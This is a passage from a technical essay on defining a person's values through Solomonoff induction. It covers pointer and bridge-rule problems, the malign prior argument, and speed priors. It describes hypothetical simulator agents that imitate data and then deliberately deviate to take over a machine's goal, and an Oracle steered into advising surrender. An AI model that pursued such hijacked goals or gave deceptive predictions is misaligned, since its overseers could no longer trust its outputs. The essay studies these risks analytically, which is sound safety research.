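The result is similar for a deterministic universe with a complicated starting state. The description of that state must contain whatever the laws don't determine, which may include all the accidents that made the woman who she is.

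### What the pointer reads

Even if the shortest program describes a whole universe and contains the woman exactly as she is, it also contains everyone else, and its pointer leads to the record. The pointer could lead to anything that carried the right characters in the right order, such as her keyboard, a memory chip, a disk or a backup copy in another country. These all fit the file equally well, so Solomonoff induction favors the one with the shortest description. That description probably doesn't lead to her brain, because a disk stores each character in a regular code at a regular spacing, while the activity that produces a keystroke is spread over huge numbers of cells and mixed up with everything else she is doing.

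These pointers give different outputs once the record ends. A pointer to the keyboard gives whatever its next user types, while a pointer to the disk might give whichever file is stored after hers, such as somebody's holiday photographs. The program in the last section, which modelled the woman together with her recording software, used its model of her to produce its output, so there was at least a reason to expect it to keep modelling her. The universe program computes her whether or not the pointer's output still depends on her.

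A landmark can make matters worse, because it can move. In the discussion of *what does solomonoff induction say about brain duplication*, a commenter imagines a few trillion identical computers, one of which has a tiny black hole beside it. Each computer runs Solomonoff induction on its own inputs, so it has to work out where it is. The computer beside the black hole has the easiest task, since "the one next to the black hole" is a very short address. But if someone moves the black hole to another computer, the address now refers to that computer, and the first computer will start to predict the second one's inputs. If the shortest pointer to the woman's file relies on a landmark like this, a definition of her values depends on nobody moving it.

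Collecting her answers on many different devices does not solve the problem, because somebody has to gather the answers into one record for the definition to refer to. The universe then contains a complete copy in one place, at the least wherever someone has written out the definition, and the pointer needs only one address. Without such a copy, the pointer would need a separate address for each device. For 100 devices at 350 bits each, that would take about 35,000 bits, and a rule that followed the woman from one device to the next might be shorter.

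Researchers could reasonably use the pointer only to find the file instead, and add a rule for tracing the file back to the person who caused it. But the file has many causes, including the woman's fingers and brain, the interviewer's questions, the designers of the software and the parents who taught her to speak. To pick out the woman, the rule needs an account of what makes her the author of her answers and the others only contributors, which the universal prior doesn't supply.

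### Asking a question that nobody asked

The definition also has to provide answers to new questions, but a program that computes a universe computes what happened and has no place to insert a new question. In the version of the method that treats the file as one long string, a deterministic universe program prints the next question that someone actually asked, so it is ruled out if the new question is different. If physics is random, the program's possible histories can be restricted to those in which the new question appears in the file. In those histories somebody had a reason to ask it, and the reason affects the answer. If the question tells the woman that she is a mathematical abstraction, most of those histories probably involve a joke, a philosophy experiment or a software fault.

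Solomonoff's operator induction seems more suitable because it takes questions as inputs, but the recorded data don't require a program to insert each question into its simulated universe and compute how the woman responds. That universe already contains a file of the recorded questions with her answers beneath them, so a program can get every recorded answer right by finding the file, searching for the question and copying the answer that follows it. Given a new question, the program may search forever, or it may find the same words in somebody else's file.

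This lookup program is probably shorter than any program that inserts questions properly, since searching for text is simpler than altering a universe. More data of the same kind won't change that, because every added answer is also in the file.

So whoever writes the definition must also write the rule for altering the universe. The rule might change the pixels on the woman's screen at a certain moment. She would then read a question that the interviewer never typed, and if she mentioned it, he would think something had gone wrong. The rule might instead change the interviewer's brain so that he decides to ask the question, but an interviewer who would ask it would differ in other ways too, and she may notice. Or the rule might choose the history closest to the real one in which she receives the question, but this requires a measure of closeness, which can favour one kind of interference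 over another. She could give a different answer in each case, and her recorded answers don't show which case is right. Tamsin Leake's proposal, which comes later, deals with this by marking a file and imagining its contents replaced.

### Whether pointer lengths are a sound measure

All these comparisons treat a program as a description of a world, followed by instructions for reading it. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post of November 2025, makes this division explicit in an argument about consciousness, based on a talk by a writer known as cube_flipper. In the argument, the best model of anyone's experience has a physics, a bridge that turns a region of space and time into an experience, and a pointer to the region that is that person. A physical bridge identifies experience with something like a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. A computational bridge identifies it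 with the computation that the brain carries out, so it has to start from the physics and work up through layers of interpretation. For an ordinary computer, these layers would run from electrical components through logic gates and machine code to the program. Each layer adds bits, so by this argument, Solomonoff induction favours the physical bridge.

The post's author finds the conclusion hard to accept, arguing that a theory of consciousness has to connect each person's own experience with a shared picture of the world, and that a good digital copy of a human could help to work out that connection. This suggests that two systems carrying out the same computation should count as having the same experience. The author also rejects the premise that computational bridges take more bits, because of a strong intuition that there is a simple general rule for deciding whether a physical object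 carries out a given computation. With such a rule, the layers would add almost no bits. But nobody has found one, and the author accepts that it might not be computable, in which case no program could contain it. A commenter adds that a physical bridge would have to grow each time a mind moved to a new kind of hardware, while a computational one could stay the same.

Defining the woman's values involves a version of this choice. A pointer to voltages in a memory chip is physical, and a pointer to what she thinks about a question is probably computational. Unless someone finds the short rule, the pointer to the chip takes fewer bits to specify.

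The division itself is also open to doubt, because the definition of the universal prior doesn't require a program to keep its world and its pointer separate, and a program that mixed them might be shorter. For example, the bits that encode the laws of physics might also serve as part of an address. The November 2025 post allows for such mixing, but its author suspects that anyone who took the program's code apart would still find the division in some form. *Law without law* (2017) goes further and doesn't assume a world at the start. It begins with an observer's states and the postulate that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what the observer will see next, so any world, and the observer's place in it, has to be derived from these.

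Even if every program did divide neatly, nobody knows the shortest pointer to anything. The 820-bit figure is the length of an address in grid coordinates, which are one method among several. A landmark or a position in some natural ordering might give one woman a much shorter address without shortening her neighbour's. The lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. An error of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^30, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the lengths that precisely.

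The differences in weight don't seem to reflect anything that matters either. Nothing inside the computer beside the black hole distinguishes it from the trillions of others, yet it gets more weight. If the universe is large enough to contain several women who typed the same file, the definition gives the most weight to whichever of them is easiest to locate. A definition can use any weights, but people can't even estimate the result of this one, as they can estimate the count of primes, so they can't tell whose values they have defined.

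Kosoy and Appel object to bridge rules on related grounds. Linking data to a computer takes about as many bits as linking them to a random clump of dust in outer space, so a learner that relies on bridge rules begins by treating the two as equally plausible descriptions of itself. Such a learner also gives too much importance to events that happen to be simple in its data. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. The exception "when all the pixels are black, the laws of physics change" takes few bits to add, although the towel has no special role in physics. The end of the woman's file is similarly easy to describe in terms of the file, so a program needs few extra bits to make her behave differently afterwards, but nothing in her life need change when the recording stops.

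They consider the reply that bridge rules don't matter much, because a thousand-bit rule can cause only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before Solomonoff induction learns it. They answer, partly on practical grounds, that for learning methods people can run, the number of mistakes can grow much faster than the length of the rule. An agent that must guess a password of n digits may need 10^n attempts, which is ten thousand for four digits and a hundred million for eight. They add that once a learner has eliminated the worthless programs, the few that remain may agree almost everywhere, so the evidence that separates them arrives slowly. A learner that has only a finished file gets no more evidence.

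Their own theory replaces the bridge rule with a mathematical operation that takes a joint hypothesis about physics and computations and works out which computations the physical universe runs. An agent then locates itself by finding where its own source code runs and on what inputs. Kosoy and Appel have proved the operation's basic properties, but not that it makes learning faster. The method assumes that the agent has its own source code, which is plausible for an AI. The woman has no such code to consult, and a program for her is what the definition is meant to find.

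## Simulated copies of the person, and who controls them

A program could reproduce the woman's file by computing a universe other than hers, one whose inhabitants have built a detailed copy of her world, and reading the file from that copy. These inhabitants, the simulators, could change what the copy does once the file ends. According to the malign prior argument, programs like this may carry much of the universal prior's weight, perhaps most of it.

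Christiano described the danger in 2011. If an agent with far greater resources simulates the person someone is trying to specify, it may be able to predict what that person will say. If it can also alter the person's surroundings, it can control the results without the person noticing. Christiano made the argument for predictions in general in 2016, and Mark Xu's 2020 post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* filled in many of the steps.

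### How simulators get into the prior

Specifying a universe may take very little information. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are live. Programmers competing to write short code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. His full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

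The weak point is the starting pattern, because nobody has shown that a pattern so small can grow into intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and that one of twelve can copy itself in a variant of the game.

Suppose such a universe produces intelligent life. Given enough time, its inhabitants may spread through most of it, learn its laws and find that they are simple. They then know that short programs compute their universe, so what they do affects the universal prior. In Xu's example, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could decide what it prints by moving the iron.

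That program is too long to matter much. Simulators would look for the places in their universe that the shortest reading rules lead to, and write their message there. They have a motive if people in other universes use the universal prior to make decisions, because whoever controls the predictions can influence the decisions. They would find such people, by simulating other universes or reasoning about them, and reproduce the data those people rely on, which keeps the simulators' program consistent with the data. When an important decision came up, they would write something different to influence it.

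Xu illustrates the detour through another universe with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to use a single command that runs ordinary Python, then write the rest in ordinary Python. If somebody had designed the new language to be safer than Python, the shortest programs would all bypass the safety features. Similarly, the shortest route to the woman's file may run through somebody else's universe, even if the person writing the definition doesn't want to involve anyone there.

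A program can match the record and then depart from it without needing extra bits for the departure. Program B, which reversed the woman's answers about future people, needed 20 bits to state that exception in its code. The simulators' program contains only physics and a starting state, and the departure follows from these through the simulators' own decisions.

### Counting the bits

Whether the simulators' programs outweigh the honest ones depends on their lengths. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, for the simple case in which both universes are deterministic and have the same laws. Applied to the woman, the program that reads her real file has length

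K(physics) + K(starting conditions of her universe) + K(pointer to her file),

and the program that reads a copy has length

K(physics) + K(starting conditions of the simulators' universe) + K(pointer to the copy's file).

Each term counts only the bits that the terms before it leave open. No term covers the simulators' computers or their means of interfering, because these arise when the program runs the physics forward. If the corresponding terms are about equal, each copy has about the same weight as the real woman. Dai supposes that the simulators have colonised their universe and run a trillion copies, or about 2^40, which gives the copies together a 40-bit advantage over her. If only one civilisation in a thousand runs such copies, the advantage falls to about 30 bits.

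But a trillion copies may be worth much less than that. If the copies are in a numbered row, a program needs about 40 bits to specify which one it reads, and a trillion programs that are each 40 bits longer together have about the same weight as one program without the extra bits. The copies are worth the full 40 bits only if each one's address is as short as a lone copy's would be, as in a system of grid coordinates. A reply in the discussion of Wyeth's post similarly denies that a civilisation with a trillion simulations gets a trillion times the weight of a civilisation with one.

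Putting a copy in an easily described location can add far more weight than making a large number of copies. Specifying one cubic centimetre of the observable universe for one second takes about 350 bits. Simulators can put the file wherever the location is easiest to describe, perhaps at a spot with a 100-bit address. That would save 250 bits, and they would need about 10^75 copies to gain as much from numbers alone. They can also write the file in the simplest possible code, which shortens the bridge rule. The woman's real file is on an ordinary disk, whose makers weren't trying to give it a short address in terms of physics. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) notes that in this setting the simulators may need only one well-placed simulation.

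Simulators save more bits by choosing which data to reproduce. A pointer in the real universe has to distinguish the woman's file from every other place where a program could read something, including the insides of stars and dust clouds. Simulators reproduce only data that will affect an important decision, so a program that reads their messages only has to specify which of those decisions is meant. If there are a million, that takes about 20 bits.

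Xu estimates the saving differently. Simulators can ignore anyone whose choice of universal machine makes the simulators' universe long to describe, which might leave between one user in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which might leave one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on the remaining cases saves between 30 and 40 bits. Xu isn't sure of these figures, and probably no one could be.

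If physics involves chance, the program for the real file also needs bits to select a history in which the woman types it. A copy that runs under the same laws is about as unlikely to type the same file, so the program for the copy's file needs about as many bits for this, and the comparison between the two programs changes little.

Either the simulated copy or the real file can have the shorter total description. Suppose the copy's address takes 100 bits, choosing the woman's file from the others takes 20, and the rarity of civilisations that try this adds another 10. The copy then takes 130 bits, which is 220 fewer than the 350 for the real file. But if a starting state that leads to such a civilisation takes 300 bits more than the starting state of her own universe, the real file's description is shorter by 80 bits. All of these numbers except the 350 are invented, and even the 350 leaves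 out the bridge rule.

### A corrupted prediction and a corrupted definition

Someone who uses the universal prior for prediction can recover from interference. If the simulators begin with 2^40 times the weight of the true program, the true program will have most of the weight after at most about 40 wrong majority predictions, because each one at least halves the total weight. Forty errors could still do great harm if they came at the worst moments, or if thousands of machines made the same error before anyone could correct it.

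Wyeth argues that even if the simulators wait patiently before intervening, a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. A complete description of a simulated world has to include when the simulators intervene. There are only so many short descriptions, so moments that have one become rarer as time passes. Wyeth concedes that the predictor could take many years to learn this, because the length of the description grows very slowly for later moments.

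Dai describes how the simulators could hold out longer. Once they have intervened in a copy, they can reuse its computers for a new copy that starts from the real history so far. But restarting can only delay the loss, because the copies' total weight in the prior is finite and each intervention that doesn't occur in reality uses up some of it.

A definition based on a finished file doesn't have this protection, because it picks a program when the record ends and no later observation counts against the choice. Simulators who target a predictor have to judge when to give up accuracy for influence, but here they only have to match the file to its last character. Testing the program on answers held back from the file wouldn't expose them, because a good copy of the woman would give those answers too. More data wouldn't help much either, because running the copy for another month takes the simulators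 more computing time but barely lengthens the program that contains them.

Another difference is that simulators can change what a machine pursues without causing it to make a mistake. If they cause a forecaster to predict rain and the day is dry, the forecast was wrong. But suppose a machine's goal is to maximise the utility function of whoever is in the shortest program that produces the file. If that person is a copy whom the simulators have altered to want what they want, the machine's goal is to maximise the simulators' utility function. A machine that works this out has correctly estimated the quantity that the definition specifies. The error is in the definition, and whoever wrote it has to notice before the machine starts pursuing the goal.

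Better reasoning could make the outcome worse, because a stronger machine might discover the simulators, while a weaker one might assume that the definition refers to the woman, as its author obviously meant.

Xu credits Christiano with a case of this kind, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that then controls the entire future. Simulators could hardly find a more important decision to influence, so Xu expects the resulting function to represent some simulated universe. It might contain a share of human values if acausal trade works. Acausal trade means bargains between parties who can't communicate but can predict one another, and it may not exist.

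Asking the copy a new question could also alert the simulators. If the definition's rule changes the pixels on her screen to show the question, nothing in the simulators' physics or software can explain the change. The simulators could infer that somebody was consulting the definition, and write the answer themselves.

### If the simulators change nothing

A faithful copy has the woman's memories and character, so she gives the same answers the woman would. If the definition needs only text, and the simulators keep running the copy and never interfere, the copy is as good as the original.

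But simulators who mean no harm may have no reason to keep running her. Historians studying how people lived in the 2020s might switch the simulation off once they have their results. Matolcsi imagines a civilisation that studies how people in younger civilisations think about the possibility of living in a simulation. Whenever a person starts thinking about it, the researchers run many branches of that person's next few hours, merge one back into a larger simulation and end the rest. If a definition picked out one of the ended branches, it would contain only a few hours of the person.

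The values of a faithful copy could also be about the wrong world. When the woman in the copy wants her daughter to be safe, the daughter is a simulated child on the simulators' computers. If the definition works from what happens inside the program, it may produce a utility function that covers that child but not the real daughter. The author would have to add a rule for translating the copy's concerns into concerns about the real world.

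It's also doubtful that the copies with the most weight would be the faithful ones. Simulators who want influence have a reason to put their copies at the shortest addresses and write the files in the simplest codes. Historians don't, so their copies are probably about as hard to locate as anything else in their universe.

### Whether simulators can reach the output

The inhabitants of a universe computed by a program can't see what the program prints. On a Turing machine with a separate output tape, their universe occupies the working tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects them. They could discover all of their physics and still not know which cells the program reads. For every program that prints 1 when it reads a certain mark, an equally short program prints 0 when it reads the same mark. Any simulators among the inhabitants therefore seem to have no way to send a deliberate message.

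The simulators can guess, however, and comparing each program's output with the real file removes the programs in which they guessed wrong. Suppose they write the woman's file at a thousand easily described places. Most reading rules miss all of them, and programs with those rules drop out as soon as their output differs from the real file. A few rules lead to one of the places, and the programs that use them remain. The simulators never find out which ones. A program that swaps the marks for 0 and 1 gets the first character wrong, so specifying which mark is which takes about one bit, as it does for the real file.

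Xu reports Christiano's related point that the difficulty isn't specific to simulators. A rule that reads the woman's real disk is complicated too. The two kinds of program compete only with each other and with any other program that reproduces the file equally well. Very simple reading rules aren't among the competitors, because they don't produce her file.

The simulators can't control rules that start too early. For example, a program that reads a Game of Life cell from the first step prints a huge number of bits before anyone has evolved who could influence them. But a rule can start late and still be short, because some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions. The program for the real file also needs a starting time, and its author can't choose one that is easy to describe.

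Other rules read a cell at every step, and the simulators may be unable to build a device that can set it to any value they like that quickly, just as the speed of light limits what people can build. Xu expects them to use the simplest channel they can control. This makes their address longer, though nobody knows by how much.

One sceptical estimate assigns these conditions 96 bits in total: 18 for a civilisation to arise, 18 for the program not to have begun printing, 40 for good guesses about an output that the civilisation can control, and 20 for its decisions to imitate important data and later depart from them. It assigns 30 bits to a program that selects important data directly, without simulators. If these figures are right, the direct program is favoured by 66 bits. But their ranges are wide, and the one for guessing the output runs from 18 to 150 bits.

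The 20 bits for the simulators' decisions imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try, which may be too pessimistic. The disagreement over the 30 bits matters more. To select important data directly, a program has to define "data that somebody will use for an important decision" in terms of cells or particles. A civilisation that wants a program to find its message can mark the location with something much easier to describe, such as the highest-energy event in its universe. The program that looks for the landmark seems shorter, but nobody has written either program.

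### Whether simulators must out-compute their targets

No computable universe can contain someone who calculates the full universal prior. Simulators in such a universe can therefore study only people who use an approximation to it, and they would probably choose one that favours fast programs. A program that runs a universe for billions of years before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the simulators might have no influence on the methods people actually use, even though they could influence the ideal prior.

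If the simulated person is running every program, a full simulation of them would include a simulation of the simulators. This inner simulation would run more slowly than the simulators' own universe, so they could never use it to look up the effects of an action before taking it.

The usual reply is that simulators can reason about their targets without fully simulating them, just as an expert on an advisory panel can work out what will persuade a government without simulating the whole government. But a rough understanding may not be enough for precise control, and nobody has shown how much control it would give.

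Most of this difficulty disappears when the goal is to define one person. The woman's year of typing involves no uncomputable step, so if her universe is computable, another computable universe can contain an exact copy of that year. Nothing in her file depends on what the universal prior predicts, so there is no loop. Speed doesn't matter either, because the definition uses the full prior, which doesn't penalize slow programs.

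The simulators still have to know or guess that somebody will give a machine such a goal. Their interference also won't affect what the machine does unless it estimates the goal well enough to take them into account.

### Whether they would bother

Simulating other universes uses computing power that the simulators could spend on things they care about directly. Xu treats the amount required as an empirical question and suggests that the simulations may be worthwhile, since that amount is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large. The simulations need more computing power if a target's data depend on precise details of its history, as one woman's answers surely do. Simulators in universes with a great deal of computing power may have enough even for that.

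Simulators can also use fewer resources by acting only some of the time. A civilisation that acts with a probability of 1 per cent loses about 7 bits of weight, which hardly matters if its advantage is large. If the simulators' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and halving their weight lowers that share only to 99.8 per cent.

Xu doubts that the simulators' different goals would make their influence cancel out, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that a single civilisation may dominate any particular decision. Even if a hundred civilisations were equally simple, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gains.

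Cancelling would be of some help to someone who wanted a yes-or-no prediction, but it wouldn't fix a definition of the woman's values. If the definition averages the utility functions of a hundred alien civilisations, it doesn't produce hers, and if it uses only the shortest program, it adopts one civilisation's function in full.

Another hope is that fear of simulators would remove their motive to interfere. If everyone decides the universal prior is unsafe, nobody uses it, so simulators gain nothing by interfering with it, and it would be safe to use after all. Xu points out that this argument fails if the inhabitants of some universes don't see the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. A person who trusts the argument enough to build a machine around the prior also gives simulators a reason to interfere.

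### The argument without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi thinks that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument. He imagines a superintelligent Oracle, a machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens and asks the Oracle whether, in ten years, humanity's President will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. Judging by ordinary evidence, humans would win the war and the President would be glad to have fought it.

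The Oracle reasons that civilisations would need few resources to run millions of short simulations of an Oracle facing such a decision, so it is probably in one. It judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would therefore show the Oracle an approving President if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war. So the Oracle predicts that the President will approve of giving in, and the real humans, who trust the Oracle, surrender territory.

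One of the two faults Matolcsi finds in the procedure is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are simulated. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens can argue that nobody would simulate his hard life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle can reply that he probably doesn't exist beyond the one sentence it has heard from him.

He thinks the humans' larger mistake was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision in the real universe affects far more than the same decision in a simulation that takes little computing power, so it should count for more even if the simulation is more likely. He applies this to his own situation, since he thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a simulation that will soon end, possibly with a thank-you message in the sky. He still wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because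 money would be worth little to him if he won and more if he lost.

This remedy makes sense for people making decisions, because they already have values for judging the stakes. A definition can't use it as easily, since its purpose is to produce those values. The definition could instead weight each candidate program by something more neutral, such as how much matter and energy the people in it control. But powerful simulators control a lot of both, so the definition would still need a rule to separate the simulators' resources from the copy's.

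Vanessa Kosoy also thinks the problem is general. In a review below Xu's post, she says it arises because the reasoner prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators would do. Her example is a being summoned by seven wizards to save their world. It soon understands the world's physics, but the physics doesn't explain why it is the summoned being instead of a milkmaid or a clump of water. A theory that simulators have chosen its point of view would explain this, saving the bits needed for a bridge rule.

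A commenter replies that people don't reason like this, and that no argument about other universes would get him to stab his family. He suggests an AI could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answers that a machine that stopped for every slight conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated small conflicts, she says, it would still act on the simulators' hypotheses, because it would consider them astronomically more likely.

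### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument because he considered Solomonoff induction good reasoning. He held that if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too, and it doesn't count as an attack. He partly changed his mind in April 2025 after discussions at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

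He came to see a specific flaw in the prior. Anyone who makes predictions knows that a physical system inside the universe is doing the reasoning, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this. It needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors rather than a dust cloud. Simulators who care only about decision-makers get much of that information without the extra bits, so they gain weight in the prior from a fact that human reasoners take for granted.

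Wyeth compares this to an argument for God. It may seem unlikely that someone would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in that person. He had expected Solomonoff induction to give such an argument little weight because it adds an unnecessary hypothesis. He now thinks the prior would give it more weight than people might.

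Wyeth still sees many obstacles for the simulators. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life without anyone writing intelligence into the program. It must probably do so fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence universes they can never visit, though he suspects that wanting this is a philosophical mistake. They may have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't fully predict. The target's universe should be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The people there must also be able to reason about the simulators.

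Even if the simulators overcome all of this, Wyeth doesn't expect them to start with an overwhelming advantage, and they lose weight as time passes. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", although he no longer thinks the argument has an obvious logical flaw.

Two of his reasons for comfort don't apply to a definition of the woman's values. The simulators' program loses no weight after her file ends, and the definition can select that program even if nobody reasons about the simulators. His doubts about whether such civilisations exist, and would care, still apply and may well be justified. But anyone writing a definition would need strong grounds for relying on those doubts, because a machine would pursue the result without any later check.

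Others accept the argument but doubt that it matters. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Matolcsi also doubts that the argument will have practical consequences any time soon. This doubt is reasonable for AI systems that don't use the universal prior, but a definition that explicitly refers to the prior can't avoid the problem that way.

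The index, last edited in February 2026, lists no post later than Wyeth's. The argument and the replies to it are still informal. One commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail at one of his obstacles, or at some other, when somebody tries to state it precisely. Another says he might pay $400 for an explanation of how the error bounds rule out programs containing agents with their own goals. He believes such agents could predict very well on average and make deliberate errors only when it suited them.

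## Changing the measure of simplicity

Simulators do well under the universal prior partly because it doesn't penalize a hypothesis for running a universe for billions of years. One possible fix is to keep the induction but change how it measures simplicity. According to an AI-generated abstract of his 2011 post on these hazards, Christiano thought such changes might fix individual problems, but not all of them.

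### Charging for running time

A speed prior, an idea Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002, gives less weight to programs that run longer. A mild version replaces a program's length |p| with

|p| + log2 t,

where t is the number of steps the program takes to print the record. Its weight is then 2^-|p| / t, so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Length has to stay in the formula. As *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) notes, running time alone doesn't give a proper prior, because infinitely many programs can share a running time and their equal weights could never add up to 1.

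Some speed priors are also computable. Filan, Leike and Hutter showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that their version can predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. An algorithm can compute this prior, but in doubly exponential time. One doubly exponential function, 2^(2^n), has more than 300,000 digits when n is 20.

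To see the effect of changing the measure, suppose that a plain table of the woman's answers takes five million bits and a fast model of her, with corrections, takes four million. One million of the model's bits describe how people in general think and talk. Another program could save that million by running a small universe until its inhabitants have worked out this general description, then feeding their model the other three million bits. It may take fewer bits to specify a civilisation with a reason to invent an algorithm that predicts a human well than to specify the algorithm directly. Wei Dai raised a similar possibility in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a proposal for an AI with no ambitions outside a sealed room, and Cohen awarded him a $120 prize for the comment.

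With invented lengths and running times, and one step for each Planck-sized cell in the history of the universe, the totals are:

| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Length + log2 of steps | Length + 1 bit per 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole universe, with pointer | 100,000 | 10^246 | 100,817 | about 10^231 |
| Simulators' universe | 3,000,000 | 10^50 | 3,000,166 | about 10^35 |
| Fast model of the woman | 4,000,000 | 10^20 | 4,000,066 | 4,100,000 |
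| Table of her answers | 5,000,000 | 5 × 10^6 | 5,000,022 | 5,000,000 |

The logarithmic charge doesn't change the order at all. It adds only 817 bits for the entire history of the universe.

Quantum mechanics could change this. Every known general method for simulating quantum physics exactly on an ordinary computer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of interacting particles. A gram of water has about 3 × 10^22 molecules, so if each one doubled the running time, log2 t for simulating it would be 3 × 10^22 bits. The universe program would then be far less simple than the fast model by this measure. But if the universal machine U is a quantum computer, the exponential slowdown disappears and the universe program is again the simpler of the two. The invariance theorem limits how much changing the machine can affect a program's length, but there is no such limit for log t.

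A penalty proportional to the number of steps is steeper than a logarithmic one, and it doesn't depend on this. In the last column of the table, every 10^15 steps adds one bit, and the fast model wins. With these figures, it wins for any penalty between one bit per 10^14 steps and one bit per 10^44. The table of answers wins if the penalty is heavier, and the simulators win if it's lighter. This wide range makes a per-step penalty look much more promising than a logarithmic one.

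The range depends on simulators being slow, though. A program could specify an agent with its own goals directly, without evolving a civilisation to produce it, and an agent about as complex as a person might need only about as many steps as the model of the woman.

Defenders of speed priors have an argument for this case too. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* compares a worker who just does a task with one who also thinks about how doing it well could help him take his boss's job, and so does more thinking for the same output. Likewise, an agent that imitates the woman until the right moment has to work out both what she would say and whether to say it. The part that works out her answer can't take longer to run than the whole program, but it can be longer in bits, as Christiano pointed out in a debate under the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen,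 2021). A short program can print a much longer program and then run it.

So penalizing running time helps the honest program, but the extra thinking may take few steps, and a small penalty would then make little difference. The 2022 post, which is mainly about trained models, describes another difficulty. The fastest program for handling many kinds of task may be one that searches for a suitable algorithm, and the fastest search may try simple algorithms first. A preference for speed would then bring back the preference for simplicity it was meant to replace.

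Penalising memory use works in a similar way. Cohen changed the prior in his 2019 proposal twice. The version published in 2020 relies on a "Space Requirements Assumption", roughly that modelling events outside the sealed room takes extra memory, which he and his colleagues tested empirically. Simulating a civilisation presumably takes more memory than simulating one woman, so the penalty would count against the simulators, but a table of answers takes less memory than either. Memory use is also a poor guide to running time, because a computer can simulate quantum physics in modest memory by adding up possible histories one at a time, which takes exponential time.

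### Whether the fast model is faithful enough

The universe program contained the whole woman, including the roughly 10^14 connections in her brain, because the laws of physics produced them. The fast model includes only what is written into it explicitly. It can't usefully be longer than the table, so it holds at most five million bits about her. A penalty that removes the simulators also removes the only short program that contained her whole brain.

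Five million bits may be plenty for predicting her ordinary answers. Cohen expected an AI with a speed prior to begin with low-fidelity models of the humans around it. He thought it could still far surpass human performance, since people manage with very rough simulations of one another. That is a good argument that rough models can be enough for competence, but someone can guess a friend's order in a restaurant without being able to say what the friend would conclude after a century of thought. Digital twins also did poorly on unfamiliar survey questions.

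A heavy penalty on running time makes the model even worse. Suppose that on three days of the year the woman thought for hours before answering, and that modelling each day's thought takes 10^19 steps. At one bit per 10^15 steps, that adds 10,000 bits for each day, whereas storing a 400-word answer takes about 2,000. The simplest program by this measure therefore stores the three answers and leaves out her deliberation, which a definition based on her reflection would need. A lighter penalty avoids this, but the model still includes a detail only if it saves more bits in describing the record than it adds.

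A richer record would help. At 16 million bits a second, the thousand electrodes from the earlier example would collect 10^14 bits in about 72 days, although much of that would be noise and they would record from only a tiny part of the brain. Fast models look good enough for a definition that needs only a broad instruction from her, but not for one that needs her to reason through something new.

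### Supplying the physics

In 2019, Christiano asked Cohen why someone who already had a great model of physics wouldn't use it to simulate the human and let that simulated person think for a very long time. Cohen answered that rough models would be useful long before anyone could run a perfect one. That answer doesn't apply to a formal specification, which doesn't have to be run.

In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned his old hope that the computationally simplest model of a sealed box would be a physical model of it. He called this "certainly plausible". For the woman, it would mean a program that simulates her body and her room, atom by atom, without the rest of the universe. Such a program would be fast compared with one that simulates the history of the universe. But a human body contains several times 10^27 atoms, and the program would have to state how they are arranged. A five-million-bit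 record is too short to justify such a long description. Simulating the history of the universe avoided that description only because the history started from something simple.

Supplying physics as a given means writing the laws into the definition and counting only the bits a program needs beyond them. In the earlier example, the laws and starting state took 10,000 of the universe program's 100,000 bits, so its length falls to 90,000. Most of what remains is the bridge rule and the pointer, which the laws don't supply. If simulators in a simpler universe can leave the same file at a place that takes 2,000 bits to describe, including their own physics, the program that reads it there is still 88,000 bits shorter. Supplying the starting state as well would save far more if that state is complicated, and Kosoy and Appel expect the state of the universe to take many more bits than the bridge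 rule. But nobody knows the state, and a program about simulators could also use it to compute what the woman typed.

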